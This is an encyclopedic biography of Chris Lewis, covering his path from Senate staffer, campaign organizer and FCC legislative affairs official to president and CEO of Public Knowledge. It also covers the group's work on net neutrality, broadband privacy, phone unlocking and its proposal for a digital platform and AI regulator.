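# Chris Lewis: from the FCC to president and CEO of Public Knowledge

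## Education, political organizing and the FCC, to 2012

Chris Lewis is an American technology-policy advocate. He has been president and chief executive of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., since July 2019, according to *Chris Lewis*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-law center at the University of Colorado.

Public Knowledge argues for free expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications and creative works, mostly by lobbying Congress and federal agencies and taking part in court cases. Gigi Sohn, a co-founder, led it from 2001 to 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gigi Sohn*. Large companies have often opposed its positions. The Los Angeles Times, in *New FCC chief Tom Wheeler taps media watchdog Gigi Sohn for role* (2013), described Sohn as a critic of media consolidation whose views on copyright often clashed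 with the entertainment industry's. When Lewis took over, Axios, in *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C* (2019), described the group as a longtime key player in debates over net neutrality, broadband and antitrust. Broadband is still a large part of its work. In October 2026, Krishnan reported in *Public Knowledge Expands Broadband Team* that the group had hired two more broadband lawyers, one of them for government affairs.

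Lewis also worked in government affairs before he joined Public Knowledge in 2012, at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, broadcasting, cable, satellite and parts of internet access. Up to five commissioners run the FCC and vote on its rules. Congress writes the statutes they act under, approves their budget and calls them to testify, so the agency has an Office of Legislative Affairs to explain and defend its policies to Congress. The office's staff don't vote on the rules. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Functions of the Office*, the office advises the commission on bills, coordinates replies to members of Congress and committees, and helps the chairman and commissioners prepare for hearings. *Inside the Office*, a 2012 FCC web page, adds that the staff brief lawmakers on the agency's decisions and help them with constituents'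 problems.

Net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block, slow or favor lawful traffic, was the policy that most needed defending in those years. Supporters worry that a cable company with its own video service has a reason to degrade a rival's. Providers usually reply that they have little to gain from blocking what their customers want, and that regulation would discourage them from investing in networks. The Los Angeles Times noted that most major cable and telephone providers had fought such rules.

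### Harvard, Roxbury and the Senate

Lewis has a bachelor's degree in Government from Harvard, probably from 2002. Most of his biographies omit the year, and the two sources that suggest 2002 don't state it outright. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Path Forward for Technology Policy*, an interview with Lewis, his Public Knowledge colleague Macpherson gives "Harvard AB '01-'02". People at Harvard generally use that double form for someone who started with one class and finished a year later. When Public Knowledge announced his promotion in 2019, it credited him with 17 years in policymaking and political activism, which also suggests 2002.

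Most of what is known about Lewis's student years comes from Lewis himself. In July 2019 Public Knowledge published his essay *My Journey to CEO and the Future of Public Knowledge*, which looks back over about 18 years and explains why they convinced him that the group's work was needed. He wrote it as a new chief executive introducing himself to supporters, and presumably chose episodes that fit that purpose. Other people's records confirm the outline of his career, but the lessons he draws from it are his own.

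Lewis writes that an internship on Capitol Hill gave him "the political bug", and that as a lifelong athlete he found the competition exciting. During his last two years at Harvard, he taught a weekly civics class to eighth graders in Roxbury, a largely Black neighborhood of Boston, and tutored in an after-school program. His students were anxious about the tests that President George W. Bush's No Child Left Behind Act required states to give every year from third to eighth grade. Lewis saw that a decision in Washington mattered a great deal to ordinary eighth graders, who felt they had no way to influence it. This is why he repeats near the end of the essay that the work of policymaking "is not a game".

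After graduating, he went home to the Washington area and took an entry-level job in the US Senate. His essay does not name the senator, but his biographies say he worked for Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Policy Press' *Chris Lewis* and *Chris Lewis* from ITIF, a Washington think tank, carry nearly the same text, which suggests a single original, and neither gives a job title or dates for the Senate work. Kennedy had been one of the main authors of No Child Left Behind. If Lewis's first job was in Kennedy's office, he went from tutoring children who dreaded the tests to working for a man who had helped write them into law, though he doesn't mention this in the essay.

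Lewis writes that entry-level Senate jobs like his were "for the connected", with pay that suited people who had money of their own. He had no such money, but getting into Harvard had given him a contact to call, and he could stay with family nearby for free. He adds that his colleagues were talented and that incompetence doesn't last long on Capitol Hill. But he objects that low pay and the need for contacts screen people out before anyone has tested their ability, so the staff who help make policy don't look like the public they serve.

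### Organizing in Virginia, Iowa and North Carolina

By the spring of 2006 Lewis had left the Senate and was Virginia director of GenerationEngage, a nonpartisan nonprofit that tried to draw young people into politics, chiefly those who had not been to college. Youth Today's *Generation Engage* (2006) reports that Adrian and Devin Talbott and Justin Rockefeller, all sons of prominent Washington figures, founded it in December 2004. It had a staff of eight, an annual budget of $650,000, and a contact list of just over 27,000 people aged 18 to 29 in three states. Its organizers held discussions in pool halls, bars, community centers and places of worship, reasoning that young adults were already there, and used video links to let groups in different towns question national politicians. Adrian Talbott admitted that it was hard to measure whether this worked. The magazine also quoted Lewis on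 the drudgery of opening a new site. He said that nearly everyone liked the idea at first but that it took "an initial tipping point" to get things moving locally.

Connection Newspapers' *Face to Face* describes one of his events in more detail. While visiting Mount Vernon High School in Northern Virginia in the spring of 2006, Lewis met students who had joined the April protests over proposed changes to immigration law. He found them passionate and well informed, and decided to use the issue to get young people involved. He teamed up with Progreso Hispano, a local group that taught immigrants English and helped them toward citizenship. On July 14, after months of planning, they brought James Moran, a Democratic congressman, and Robert McDonnell, Virginia's Republican attorney general, to a small conference room to meet more than fifty people. The two officials disagreed over guest workers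 and over whether undocumented students should pay the lower in-state rate for college. A woman from Honduras told them about waiting more than a year for a conditional residency visa. "Young people don't suffer from a lack of interest," Lewis said when he introduced the guests. He thought they lacked access, and that direct access would do more for them than demonstrations.

That is close to what he wrote thirteen years later about his Roxbury students, so he did not invent the theme for the essay.

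He then joined Barack Obama's presidential campaign. A directory of campaign staff, *Obama General Election Campaign Organization, North Carolina* (Appleman, 2009), lists him as regional field director for North Central Iowa during the caucus campaign and then as field director for North Carolina in the general election. A field director oversees door-knocking, phone calls to voters and volunteer recruitment. In North Carolina the campaign had 50 offices, and two deputies worked under Lewis. Obama won the state by about 14,000 votes out of more than four million, becoming the first Democratic presidential candidate to carry it since 1976. The field operation, like many other factors, could have decided a race that close, but nobody can say how much Lewis contributed to the result.

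In the 2019 essay, Lewis draws a lesson about listening from his years as an organizer. He writes that whenever he came to a new place, he looked for somewhere to meet local people and listen to what they could teach him about it. He liked bars, barbershops and churches, and also high schools and community colleges, because young people were candid. Some of the conversations were hard, as when he brought young immigrants in Virginia together with residents who were protesting at the sites where immigrant men waited for day labor. In Iowa he struggled with white liberals, some of them inside the campaign, who said they supported racial equity but were uneasy around Black staff and an energized Black electorate. He writes that people did not end up agreeing on everything, but sometimes they came to appreciate the other side's view. The story of the Mount Vernon students is some independent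 evidence that he worked this way at the time, since he listened first there and chose the topic afterward.

### The FCC years

Lewis's biographies don't give the date he joined the FCC. According to The Hill's *Public Knowledge hires FCC's Christopher Lewis*, he had been there for more than three years when he left in 2012, so he must have started by the end of 2009. He had been busy with the campaign until November 2008. His first known assignment, according to the Benton Institute's *New Staff at FCC*, was as a senior advisor on the policy team for the digital television transition, after which older sets with an antenna needed a converter box. Full-power stations turned off their analog signals on June 12, 2009, so he was probably at the agency by the first half of that year, before Julius Genachowski, the chairman he would later advise, took office on June 29.

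He next handled legislative affairs for the team that wrote the National Broadband Plan. Congress had ordered the plan in the economic stimulus law of 2009. The FCC announced senior staff for it that August and published the plan in March 2010. It set a goal of affordable service at 100 megabits per second for 100 million homes by 2020. It also proposed freeing 500 megahertz of radio spectrum for broadband within ten years and turning the federal subsidy for rural telephone service into one for internet access. The FCC could not carry out all of the plan's recommendations on its own, so the team needed someone who could talk to congressional offices. For instance, auctions in which television stations would give up airwaves for a share of the proceeds needed a new statute, which Congress passed in February 2012.

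Lewis moved from the broadband team to the Office of Legislative Affairs, first as a legislative analyst. In May 2011 the director left to work for a member of Congress, and Lewis became acting deputy director in the reshuffle. Eggerton reported in *FCC's Genachowski Appoints Guice Director Of Office Of Legislative Affairs* that the chairman had made the appointment permanent. The article is undated but, judging by the events it mentions, probably dates from late 2011, so Lewis held the full title for about a year at most. Genachowski called Lewis's "insights and dedication" essential to the agency's outreach to Congress, though such praise is standard in appointment announcements.

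There was plenty of outreach to do. In December 2010 the FCC had adopted its open internet rules by three votes to two. All broadband providers had to disclose how they managed their networks. Providers of fixed service, such as cable companies, could not block lawful content, applications or devices, or discriminate unreasonably among lawful traffic. Mobile providers got lighter treatment: they could not block websites or applications that competed with their own voice and video calling, but the ban on discrimination did not cover them. Republicans in Congress tried to cancel the rules. The House voted to do so in April 2011, and the Senate refused that November. Eggerton mentions congressional inquiries into how the FCC had made the rules among the things keeping the office busy. (A federal appeals court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination in January 2014, after Lewis had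 left, and let the disclosure rule stand.)

The rest of the correspondence was more varied. The FCC's *Legislative Affairs Headlines* lists the chairman's letters to Congress between April and July 2011. Some dealt with national disputes, such as those over AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile or over LightSquared's plan to run a mobile network on satellite frequencies next to those used by GPS. Others concerned a single school district's appeal over internet subsidies or one community radio station's application. All went out in Genachowski's name, and the list doesn't show which ones Lewis worked on.

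His influence is harder to establish. The Hill reported that he advised Genachowski on legislative and political strategy and worked on net neutrality, privacy, spectrum policy and the National Broadband Plan. That is a wide range for someone whose highest post was second in a support office, but advising or working on an issue is not the same as deciding it. He was also not the chairman's only adviser on Congress. When Genachowski named his staff in June 2009, he gave his senior counselor, Colin Crowell, "particular responsibility" for several areas, including legislative matters, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Julius Genachowski*. The Hill and the FCC's announcements show that Lewis knew the issues well enough to explain them to Congress and knew which offices to call, but neither credits him with the content of the broadband plan or the open internet rules.

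In his 2019 essay, Lewis never mentions the FCC by name, and all the stories he tells are from before he worked there. In 2012 he joined Public Knowledge, which was already campaigning for net neutrality rules from outside the government.

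## Government affairs and leadership at Public Knowledge, from 2012

Lewis joined Public Knowledge as vice president for government affairs and held that job for seven years. At an advocacy group, the job is mostly lobbying. Government affairs staff follow bills through Congress, meet the aides of lawmakers who will vote on them, suggest changes to the text, look for sponsors in both parties, and persuade other groups to sign joint letters. Lewis had explained the chairman's decisions to Congress when he was at the FCC, but now he was asking Congress to act. Axios called him the group's "chief lobbyist" in 2019 and reported that he had led its political operations.

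Lobbying happens mostly in private, so the best evidence of Lewis's role is the statements Public Knowledge published under his name as bills moved through Congress. They show what the group wanted and that he often spoke for it on congressional matters, but not whether he changed anyone's vote. He spoke for campaigns on phone unlocking, broadband privacy and net neutrality, among others. Of these three, only the phone unlocking campaign ended in a law the group wanted.

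### Phone unlocking

American carriers sold many phones with a software lock that kept them from working on a rival's network. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and a phone's software is copyrighted. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, grants exemptions. One exemption covered phone unlocking, but the Librarian declined to renew it for new phones. From January 2013, customers who unlocked a new phone without the carrier's permission risked breaking federal law, even if they owned the phone outright. More than 114,000 people petitioned the White House to change this, and it agreed.

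Public Knowledge wanted Congress to restore the exemption and to reform the DMCA more broadly, so that people could break a lock when doing so infringed no copyright. In February 2014 the House Judiciary Committee released a bill that let consumers unlock their phones but excluded "bulk unlocking", in which a business unlocks many phones, usually to resell them. Sherwin Siy, who ran the group's legal work, objected in a Public Knowledge statement that the exclusion could imply that unlocking had something to do with copyright.

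Lewis spoke for the group that summer, when Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley revised the Senate's version of the bill. In a Public Knowledge statement, he backed the new text and urged the Senate to pass it quickly. He noted that it did not address bulk unlocking and that it let customers get help from someone else, which mattered to people who lacked the technical skill to do the unlocking themselves. He also asked Congress to look for other cases in which breaking a lock does not infringe copyright. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President Obama signed it in August 2014.

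The group therefore got its narrow demand but not its broad one, because the ban in the DMCA stayed as it was and the exemption still came up for review every three years. eBay Main Street's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Permanently Enable Cell Phone* (2015) describes a House bill that would have made the right to unlock permanent and extended it to other devices, but Congress did not enact it. It's hard to credit Lewis with much of the success, because a bill backed by the White House, both parties and a large petition might well have passed without him.

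### Broadband privacy

In October 2016 the FCC adopted privacy rules for internet providers, which can see much of what their customers do online. According to New America's *Congress Takes Sledgehammer to Broadband Privacy Rules Through Congressional Review Act* (2017), providers would need a customer's affirmative consent before using or disclosing sensitive information, including browsing history and app use, for marketing. They would also have to explain their privacy policies clearly and tell customers about most data breaches.

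Donald Trump won the presidency the next month, and opponents of the rules turned to the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each chamber, without the sixty votes most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule. In January 2017, Public Knowledge was one of more than 15 groups that asked the leaders of both parties to leave the privacy rules alone. Congress narrowly voted to repeal them anyway, and Trump signed the repeal on April 3.

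In that day's Public Knowledge statement, Lewis said that Trump had "signed away the only rules that guarantee Americans a choice" about whether providers sell or give away their sensitive data. Business groups thought such criticism misleading, and Crenshaw (2017), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, denied that Congress had authorized providers to sell data indiscriminately. He had a point, since the consent requirement had not yet taken effect and the repeal gave providers no new permission. But the repeal also barred the FCC from writing similar rules, so even a friendlier commission could not simply reverse this defeat for Public Knowledge. New America's *President Trump Wipes Out Internet Privacy Rules* (2017) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy at most other companies, had no authority over broadband providers at the time.

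### Net neutrality, from the 2015 rules to California's grant

The fight over net neutrality has lasted for all of Lewis's time at the group. The central legal dispute is how to classify broadband. US communications law distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries its customers' data and has duties like those of a telephone company, from an "information service", which the FCC can regulate only lightly. The FCC's 2010 rules failed in court because the agency had imposed the duties of a telecommunications service on broadband while still classifying it as an information service. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and paid "fast lanes". A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order in 2016 and declined to rehear the case in 2017.

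By then Republicans controlled the FCC, and in December 2017 they voted to repeal the rules. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the same day that he would try to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, and Lewis issued a statement in support. Early that year, a colleague of Lewis had objected to Congress using the act as a "blunt instrument" against the privacy rules. Public Knowledge now wanted Congress to use it against the repeal. The group also sued the FCC.

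Fifty senators had declared their support by the time Markey's allies forced the resolution to the floor. It passed on May 16, 2018, by 52 votes to 47, with three Republicans in favor, according to Fight for the Future (2018), a digital-rights group that had organized protests against the repeal. Lewis thanked the senators by name in a Public Knowledge statement. He cited polls in which 86 percent of Americans and 82 percent of Republicans wanted to keep strong rules, and he blamed cable and telephone lobbyists for making the issue controversial in Washington. He said that without rules, the internet would become more like cable television, with some content available only to those who could pay more.

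Some of this was overstated. Lewis said the companies were "clear that they would block or prefer some content", yet later in the same statement he dismissed their promises, arguing that they could legally break them at any time. The second argument is better because it doesn't depend on anyone having announced a plan to block websites.

Opponents also doubted that the resolution would work. TechFreedom, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, argued that the Congressional Review Act could not bring back the 2015 classification, and exchanged published arguments with Public Knowledge about it. TechFreedom wanted the House to pass a separate net neutrality bill. The House never voted on the resolution, so the legal question was not tested. The repeal took effect on June 11, 2018, and in October 2019 the appeals court upheld most of it. But the judges ruled that the FCC could not impose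 a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, which left room for the one California had passed in 2018.

Under President Biden, the FCC reclassified broadband again and restored the net neutrality rules in April 2024. The industry sued, and Public Knowledge joined the case on the FCC's side. In January 2025, three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously struck the rules down. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Quiet on Net Neutrality* explains that the judges relied partly on *Loper Bright*, a June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Until then, courts had usually let each new FCC majority choose its own classification. The Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband is an information service, so a future Democratic majority can't restore the rules simply by voting, as the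 last one did.

Public Knowledge and its allies chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling by the August 8, 2025, deadline. In Public Knowledge's *Public Interest Groups Decline To Seek Supreme Court Review*, its legal director, John Bergmayer, said the group would keep fighting for affordable broadband and consumer protection in the states. Matt Wood of Free Press, another of the groups, more bluntly cited the hostility of the Court's majority. By not appealing, the groups avoided a loss that would have bound every court in the country. Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute expected to bring the question to the Supreme Court in a later case, since the ruling conflicted with those of two other circuits.

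The state laws soon came under pressure as well. In November 2025 the Trump administration issued terms for BEAD, a grant program Congress created in 2021 to build broadband networks. A state that takes the money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules and any rules that affect the price of broadband. California stood to receive $1.4 billion, enough to connect 270,000 people. Public Knowledge estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. That is an advocate's upper estimate, and most of the loss would presumably occur only if California stopped enforcing its laws.

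In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, Van Schewick (2026) urged the state to challenge the condition in court before taking the money. She recalled that Verizon had throttled the connection of Santa Clara County firefighters during a huge wildfire in the summer of 2018. California instead took the riskier course of accepting the grant while disputing the conditions and promising to stand by its laws, as Johnson (2026) reported on November 3 in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. Two days later, in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, Neenan (2026) reported that a letter from the state's utility regulator had not persuaded the federal agency that runs the program. There are now no federal net neutrality rules, and the country's strongest state net neutrality law depends on how that dispute ends.

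### The school board and the 2019 succession

For most of his years as a lobbyist, Lewis also held elected office. He joined the nine-member school board of Alexandria, Virginia, in January 2013, and his colleagues made him vice chair a year later. In Connection Newspapers' *School Board–Alexandria District C*, a questionnaire for the 2015 election, he described pressing the board to redraw attendance zones and pay for new classrooms to relieve overcrowding. He won a second term that November. His service probably ended in 2018, the year given in his Silicon Flatirons biography. Board terms last three years, according to Ballotpedia's *Christopher Lewis (Alexandria City School Board)*, so his second should have ended around the close of that year. Axios still called him a member in July 2019, probably by mistake.

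On July 15, 2019, Public Knowledge announced that Lewis would be its third president and chief executive, after Gigi Sohn and Gene Kimmelman. Kimmelman, a former chief counsel of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, stayed on as a senior adviser to work on competition in technology and develop the group's fellowship program. At the same time, Public Knowledge promoted Eboni Speight to chief operating officer, Bergmayer to legal director, and Phillip Berenbroick to policy director. Bergmayer specialized in copyright and the liability of online platforms for what their users do, and Berenbroick in broadband, media mergers, radio spectrum and copyright.

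The Public Knowledge announcement listed equally familiar priorities: net neutrality, the big telecommunications mergers then awaiting decisions, the market power of the largest technology companies, and privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In his own statement, Lewis restated the group's mission.

Neither the announcement nor the essay that Lewis published with it mentions AI. In the essay he worried that market forces on the internet were threatening free expression, that copyright and communications law had fallen behind technology, and that the public had come to distrust both technology and government. AI could have fit any of these concerns, and the group had already published a paper on it in 2018. Its omission suggests that in 2019 neither Lewis nor his board saw AI as a reason for supporters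 to care about the group.

### Lewis as chief executive

Lewis told Axios that the group's mission would stay the same, but that he wanted to combine the expertise of the older public-interest organizations with the voice of the next generation. The main means he named was the fellowship program, which trains young advocates from varied backgrounds. Axios reported that as vice president he had already used it to connect young people from disadvantaged communities with policymakers. The program goes a small way toward addressing his complaint about who gets entry-level jobs in the Senate. He also continued to argue the group's case in person, and has testified to Congress on broadband equity, which concerns who can get and afford an internet connection.

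In 2022 Public Knowledge helped launch the Movement for a Better Internet, a coalition that wants the public interest to guide how the internet develops. It had about 70 member organizations by late 2023. Such a coalition likely appeals to lobbyists because a congressional office will pay more attention to a demand that dozens of groups share.

Lewis later took a 12-week sabbatical from March 10 to June 1, almost certainly in 2025. The Public Knowledge notice gives no year, but it says he had put off the leave to keep the leadership stable after the COVID pandemic, and 2025 is the only year since then in which those dates run from a Monday to a Sunday. The board made Meredith Whipple, the chief of staff, interim chief executive. Staff can request up to 12 weeks of paid leave after seven years and must then stay at least another year. Lewis had reached seven years in 2019, when he became chief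 executive. If the sabbatical was in 2025, Whipple was in charge while the group and its allies were considering a Supreme Court appeal, and Lewis returned before the August deadline.

Public Knowledge raises money from donors, and at one point it hired a director of development to lead its fundraising. In 2019 Lewis praised Speight for running the office well on "the limited resources of a nonprofit". The group is still adding people, mainly for broadband. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *Angie Kronenberg Joins Public Knowledge's Board of Directors* (2026) reported that Kronenberg had spent 11 years as president of INCOMPAS, a telecommunications trade association, after advising a Democratic FCC commissioner. Krishnan reported that two lawyers joined in October, Raza Panjwani as a senior policy counsel and Jasmine Held-Hernandez in government affairs. Their work includes consumer protection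 and the price of broadband. In 2025 Panjwani had spoken for New America's Open Technology Institute, one of the group's allies in the net neutrality case. A month after the two lawyers joined, according to Targeted News Service, the group promoted Morgan Wilsmann to senior policy analyst "To Advance Democratic Digital Governance", a broader subject than broadband.

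## How AI entered the agenda through the idea of an expert regulator

Lewis left AI out of his 2019 essay, but his colleagues had already begun work on it. On October 31, 2018, Public Knowledge released *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*, a white paper by its general counsel, Ryan Clough, as Branigan reported in *Advocates Call For New US Federal Authority On Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Clough thought that AI could misjudge anybody, but that it was much likelier to misjudge people with little power, who also had less recourse. He proposed a new federal authority to lend expertise to the rest of the government. In its announcement, Public Knowledge listed five goals for it:

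- strengthen the agencies that regulate particular industries, and take on the overarching problems that AI raises
- protect public values when the government buys and uses AI
- recruit AI practitioners into the civil service and build lasting, centralized expertise
- find the major gaps in the laws that govern AI
- coordinate strategy on international AI governance

The five goals mostly involve helping other parts of government. A health agency that had to judge a diagnostic algorithm, for instance, could have turned to the authority's engineers. None of the goals involves writing rules for companies or fining them.

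In *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (May 2019), Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, urged Congress to regulate digital platforms as an industry, as it had once done with telephones and broadcasting. By a platform he meant an internet service that connects two or more groups of users. At least one group must be open to the public, and members of the public can play several roles, such as posting videos and watching them. Such services have strong network effects, meaning they become more useful as more people join, which makes it hard for a newcomer to compete.

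Feld's regulator could require platforms to let users take their data elsewhere, open their technical interfaces to competitors, or stop discriminating against businesses that depend on them. Most of these rules would apply only to dominant firms, which he proposed to identify by the "cost of exclusion", meaning what a person or business loses when shut out of a platform. He thought breakups would be so hard to carry out that Congress should start with rules on conduct. He left open whether Congress should create a new agency or expand an existing one.

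AI comes up in the book's foreword, where Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, warned that the companies with the most data would control the development of more intelligent algorithms. Feld suggested changes to the algorithms that recommend content, but AI does not appear in the book's summary or chapter titles.

### The two proposals merge in 2023

On March 7, 2023, Lewis testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee. ChatGPT had been public for about three months, but his written testimony, *Reining in Dominant Platforms* (2023), does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". He came closest when he said that a digital regulator could "help carefully craft the future of algorithmic oversight and accountability", which could refer to chatbots but just as easily to the ranking of posts on Facebook. He cites Feld's book twice in his footnotes but does not cite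 Clough's paper.

Ten weeks later, on May 16, the group sent a letter to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy and technology. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI. In the Public Knowledge letter (2023), Charlotte Slaiman, the group's competition policy director, wrote that existing agencies should use their current powers against fraudulent or discriminatory AI products, but that the best approach was a new expert authority to coordinate and advise across the federal government. The new authority was Clough's idea, and she quoted his paper. She proposed placing it inside Feld's platform regulator and asked Congress to give its experts the power to "set and enforce rules", which Clough's five goals had not included.

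Lewis presumably approved of a position his organization sent to the Senate, but he didn't sign the letter, and nothing shows that he himself connected the two ideas. By November 2023, the group had a list of AI duties for the regulator.

The two ideas don't fit together perfectly. Much of what worried Clough, such as the government's own use of AI, has little to do with platforms. It's also unclear whether a chatbot meets Feld's definition, since it can answer one person's question without connecting that person to anyone else. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, avoids this problem by treating AI as "both a tool and a digital platform". It also gives the more practical reason that AI's high capital costs and small number of skilled specialists limit competition, much as network effects do among platforms. That is a fair argument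 for one agency to oversee competition in both markets, but not for that agency to oversee how a hospital or a welfare office uses AI.

### The argument Lewis made to the Senate

Lewis started from the claim that the dominant platforms form a distinct sector. They affect how people shop, talk to each other, get news and form political opinions, and people can't avoid them even if they want to. He cited the journalist Kashmir Hill, who tried in 2019 to live without the five biggest technology companies and called it "hell".

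This shows that the companies are powerful, but not that they belong to one sector, since a shop, a search engine and a social network do different things. MacCarthy (2026), in *Key functions of a digital regulatory agency*, supports a new regulator but wants the law to list the lines of business it covers, such as search, social media and online commerce, and to provide a way to extend the list. Public Knowledge accepts that Etsy raises different issues from ChatGPT, but would have one agency regulate both under different rules. A list makes it clearer who has to obey, while a general definition covers new products sooner. This difference matters a lot for AI, which was hardly a consumer product when Feld wrote his book.

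Lewis then argued that competition could push platforms to offer fewer ads or better tools against harassment, but that other harms needed consumer protection law. His first choice was a comprehensive privacy law like the ADPPA, a bipartisan 2022 House bill that Congress had not enacted.

He also did not think that antitrust law could produce enough competition by itself. Network effects tend to tip these markets toward a single winner, and the winners control bottlenecks between businesses and their customers, so a court victory might not restore competition for long. He still praised the government's lawsuits against Google and Facebook. In its later answers to common questions, the group added that antitrust cases take years and bind only the companies in court, whereas a rule binds every platform. Feld pointed out in a Public Knowledge announcement that by April 2025 the government had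 spent five years suing Google and Meta, with more litigation to come.

Lewis thought Congress was too slow and had too little technical expertise to write the rules itself. If Congress gets a detail wrong, he said, "it literally takes an act of Congress to fix it". An agency could build up knowledge and change its rules as the industry changed.

Congress is partly responsible for its lack of expertise. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, notes that congressional committees have just over half the staff they had at their peak in the early 1990s, and wants Congress to rebuild its staff. More staff would help Congress draft laws and supervise any agency it created. It would do less to help Congress act quickly, because even a well-staffed Congress has to pass a new law each time the rules need to change.

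Lewis concluded from this that the country needed a new expert agency with authority over competition, privacy and other consumer protection. But his reasons support expert regulation in general, and Congress could instead give that authority to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. In comments to the White House for the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), three critics of new AI rules, Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout, argued that existing laws, enforced by agencies such as the FTC, already address most harms from AI.

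The group replies that the FTC lacks experience with platforms and tends to act after the damage is done. It also opposes expanding the FCC, which might favor the network companies it has always regulated. It concedes that both agencies could hire the experts they lack, but thinks a new agency would probably be cheaper and more efficient. This last claim is the weakest part of the reply because the group gives no estimate of the cost. The argument about existing law is strongest when someone uses a new tool to do something already illegal. Using a chatbot to commit fraud is still fraud, as Slaiman's letter more or less accepted. The argument is weaker where no statute covers the conduct, for example when a platform ranks its own products above its competitors'.

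### The breakup of the Bell System

Lewis's historical example was the breakup of the Bell System. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the dominant long-distance network, and the factory that made their equipment. The Justice Department sued it in 1974 for using its local monopolies to hold back competitors in the other two businesses. AT&T settled in 1982, and in 1984 its local companies became seven independent regional firms. Other long-distance carriers still had to reach their customers over the local companies' wires, so someone had to set the terms and charges for that access, and the FCC did much of that work.

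Lewis said the FCC's involvement broadened the remedies available to the judge. More generally, an expert agency can check a defendant's factual claims, provide the rules a remedy depends on, and fix the remedy if it falls short. An antitrust court can't easily do this on its own, because judges are generalists and don't want to run an industry for years.

By 1974 the FCC had supervised AT&T for forty years without ending its monopoly, and AT&T argued in court that this supervision exempted it from antitrust law. The judge disagreed, but in 2004, in a case about Verizon, the Supreme Court treated existing telephone regulation as a reason not to extend antitrust duties. A digital regulator could therefore give platforms a defense against antitrust claims that they don't have now. Feld wants Congress to leave antitrust law in force alongside the new agency, but the telephone law in the Verizon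 case had a clause that did this, and it didn't change the result.

### Capture, the courts and the president

Regulators sometimes end up serving the industry they regulate, which economists call capture. They depend on companies for information, they may hope to work for them later, and complicated rules suit firms that can afford many lawyers. It is reasonable to be a bit suspicious when the firms ask for regulation themselves, as Altman did. Public Knowledge had noticed the same thing in 2021, when it headed a blog post "Frances Haugen Wants A Digital Regulator — And So Does Facebook". (Haugen was a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents.)

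Feld grants that badly designed regulation can benefit incumbents. His main safeguard is that the new agency should not displace state regulators or the federal antitrust and consumer protection agencies, so that they can still act if it does nothing or abuses its powers. He also wants private parties to be able to sue.

Other critics worry more about an agency that is too strong. In 2020 Wheeler proposed a similar regulator with the antitrust lawyer Phil Verveer and Lewis's predecessor, Gene Kimmelman. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, objected that it would have "broad and unchecked" powers over both platforms and internet providers. Broad discretion makes both capture and abuse more damaging. But discretion is mainly what Lewis wanted an agency to have, because otherwise it would have to go back to Congress whenever technology changed.

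More than a year after Lewis testified, the courts made such discretion harder to grant with *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that later helped overturn the FCC's net neutrality rules. Feld and Lisa Macpherson, the group's policy director, acknowledged the problem in their April 2025 paper, *Building the Digital Platform Commission*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025), they argued that a new statute, though difficult, is better than stretching an old one.

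This reply is sound but incomplete. The FCC lost on net neutrality because it applied old categories to broadband, and *Loper Bright* still lets Congress give an agency discretion if the statute says so. But Congress would then have to spell out in advance what the agency may do about technology that, by Lewis's own argument, Congress doesn't understand well. Wheeler (2026) warns in *Governing the AI Transition* that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know.

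Presidential control is a bigger problem. Feld and Macpherson recommended an independent commission similar to the FCC. Its independence would have depended mostly on a rule that the president could not fire commissioners just for disagreeing with him. President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners the month before the paper came out. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold one of those firings and overturned a 1935 precedent, as Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants an AI commission with perhaps five members but doubts that Congress can now make it independent. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire its members without cause, though no court would enforce that promise.

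The FCC shows what can go wrong with an expert regulator, and Public Knowledge has been among its loudest critics. In a Public Knowledge release from the summer of 2025 or later, Lewis said that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, "must end his intimidation of media companies" and his threats of retribution for legal speech. In November 2025, the group held a mock oversight hearing in Washington. Wheeler said there that an executive order requiring White House approval of some FCC actions "destroys the concept of an independent agency", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Former Officials* (2025). Carr has told Congress that the FCC is not formally independent, as Brookings notes.

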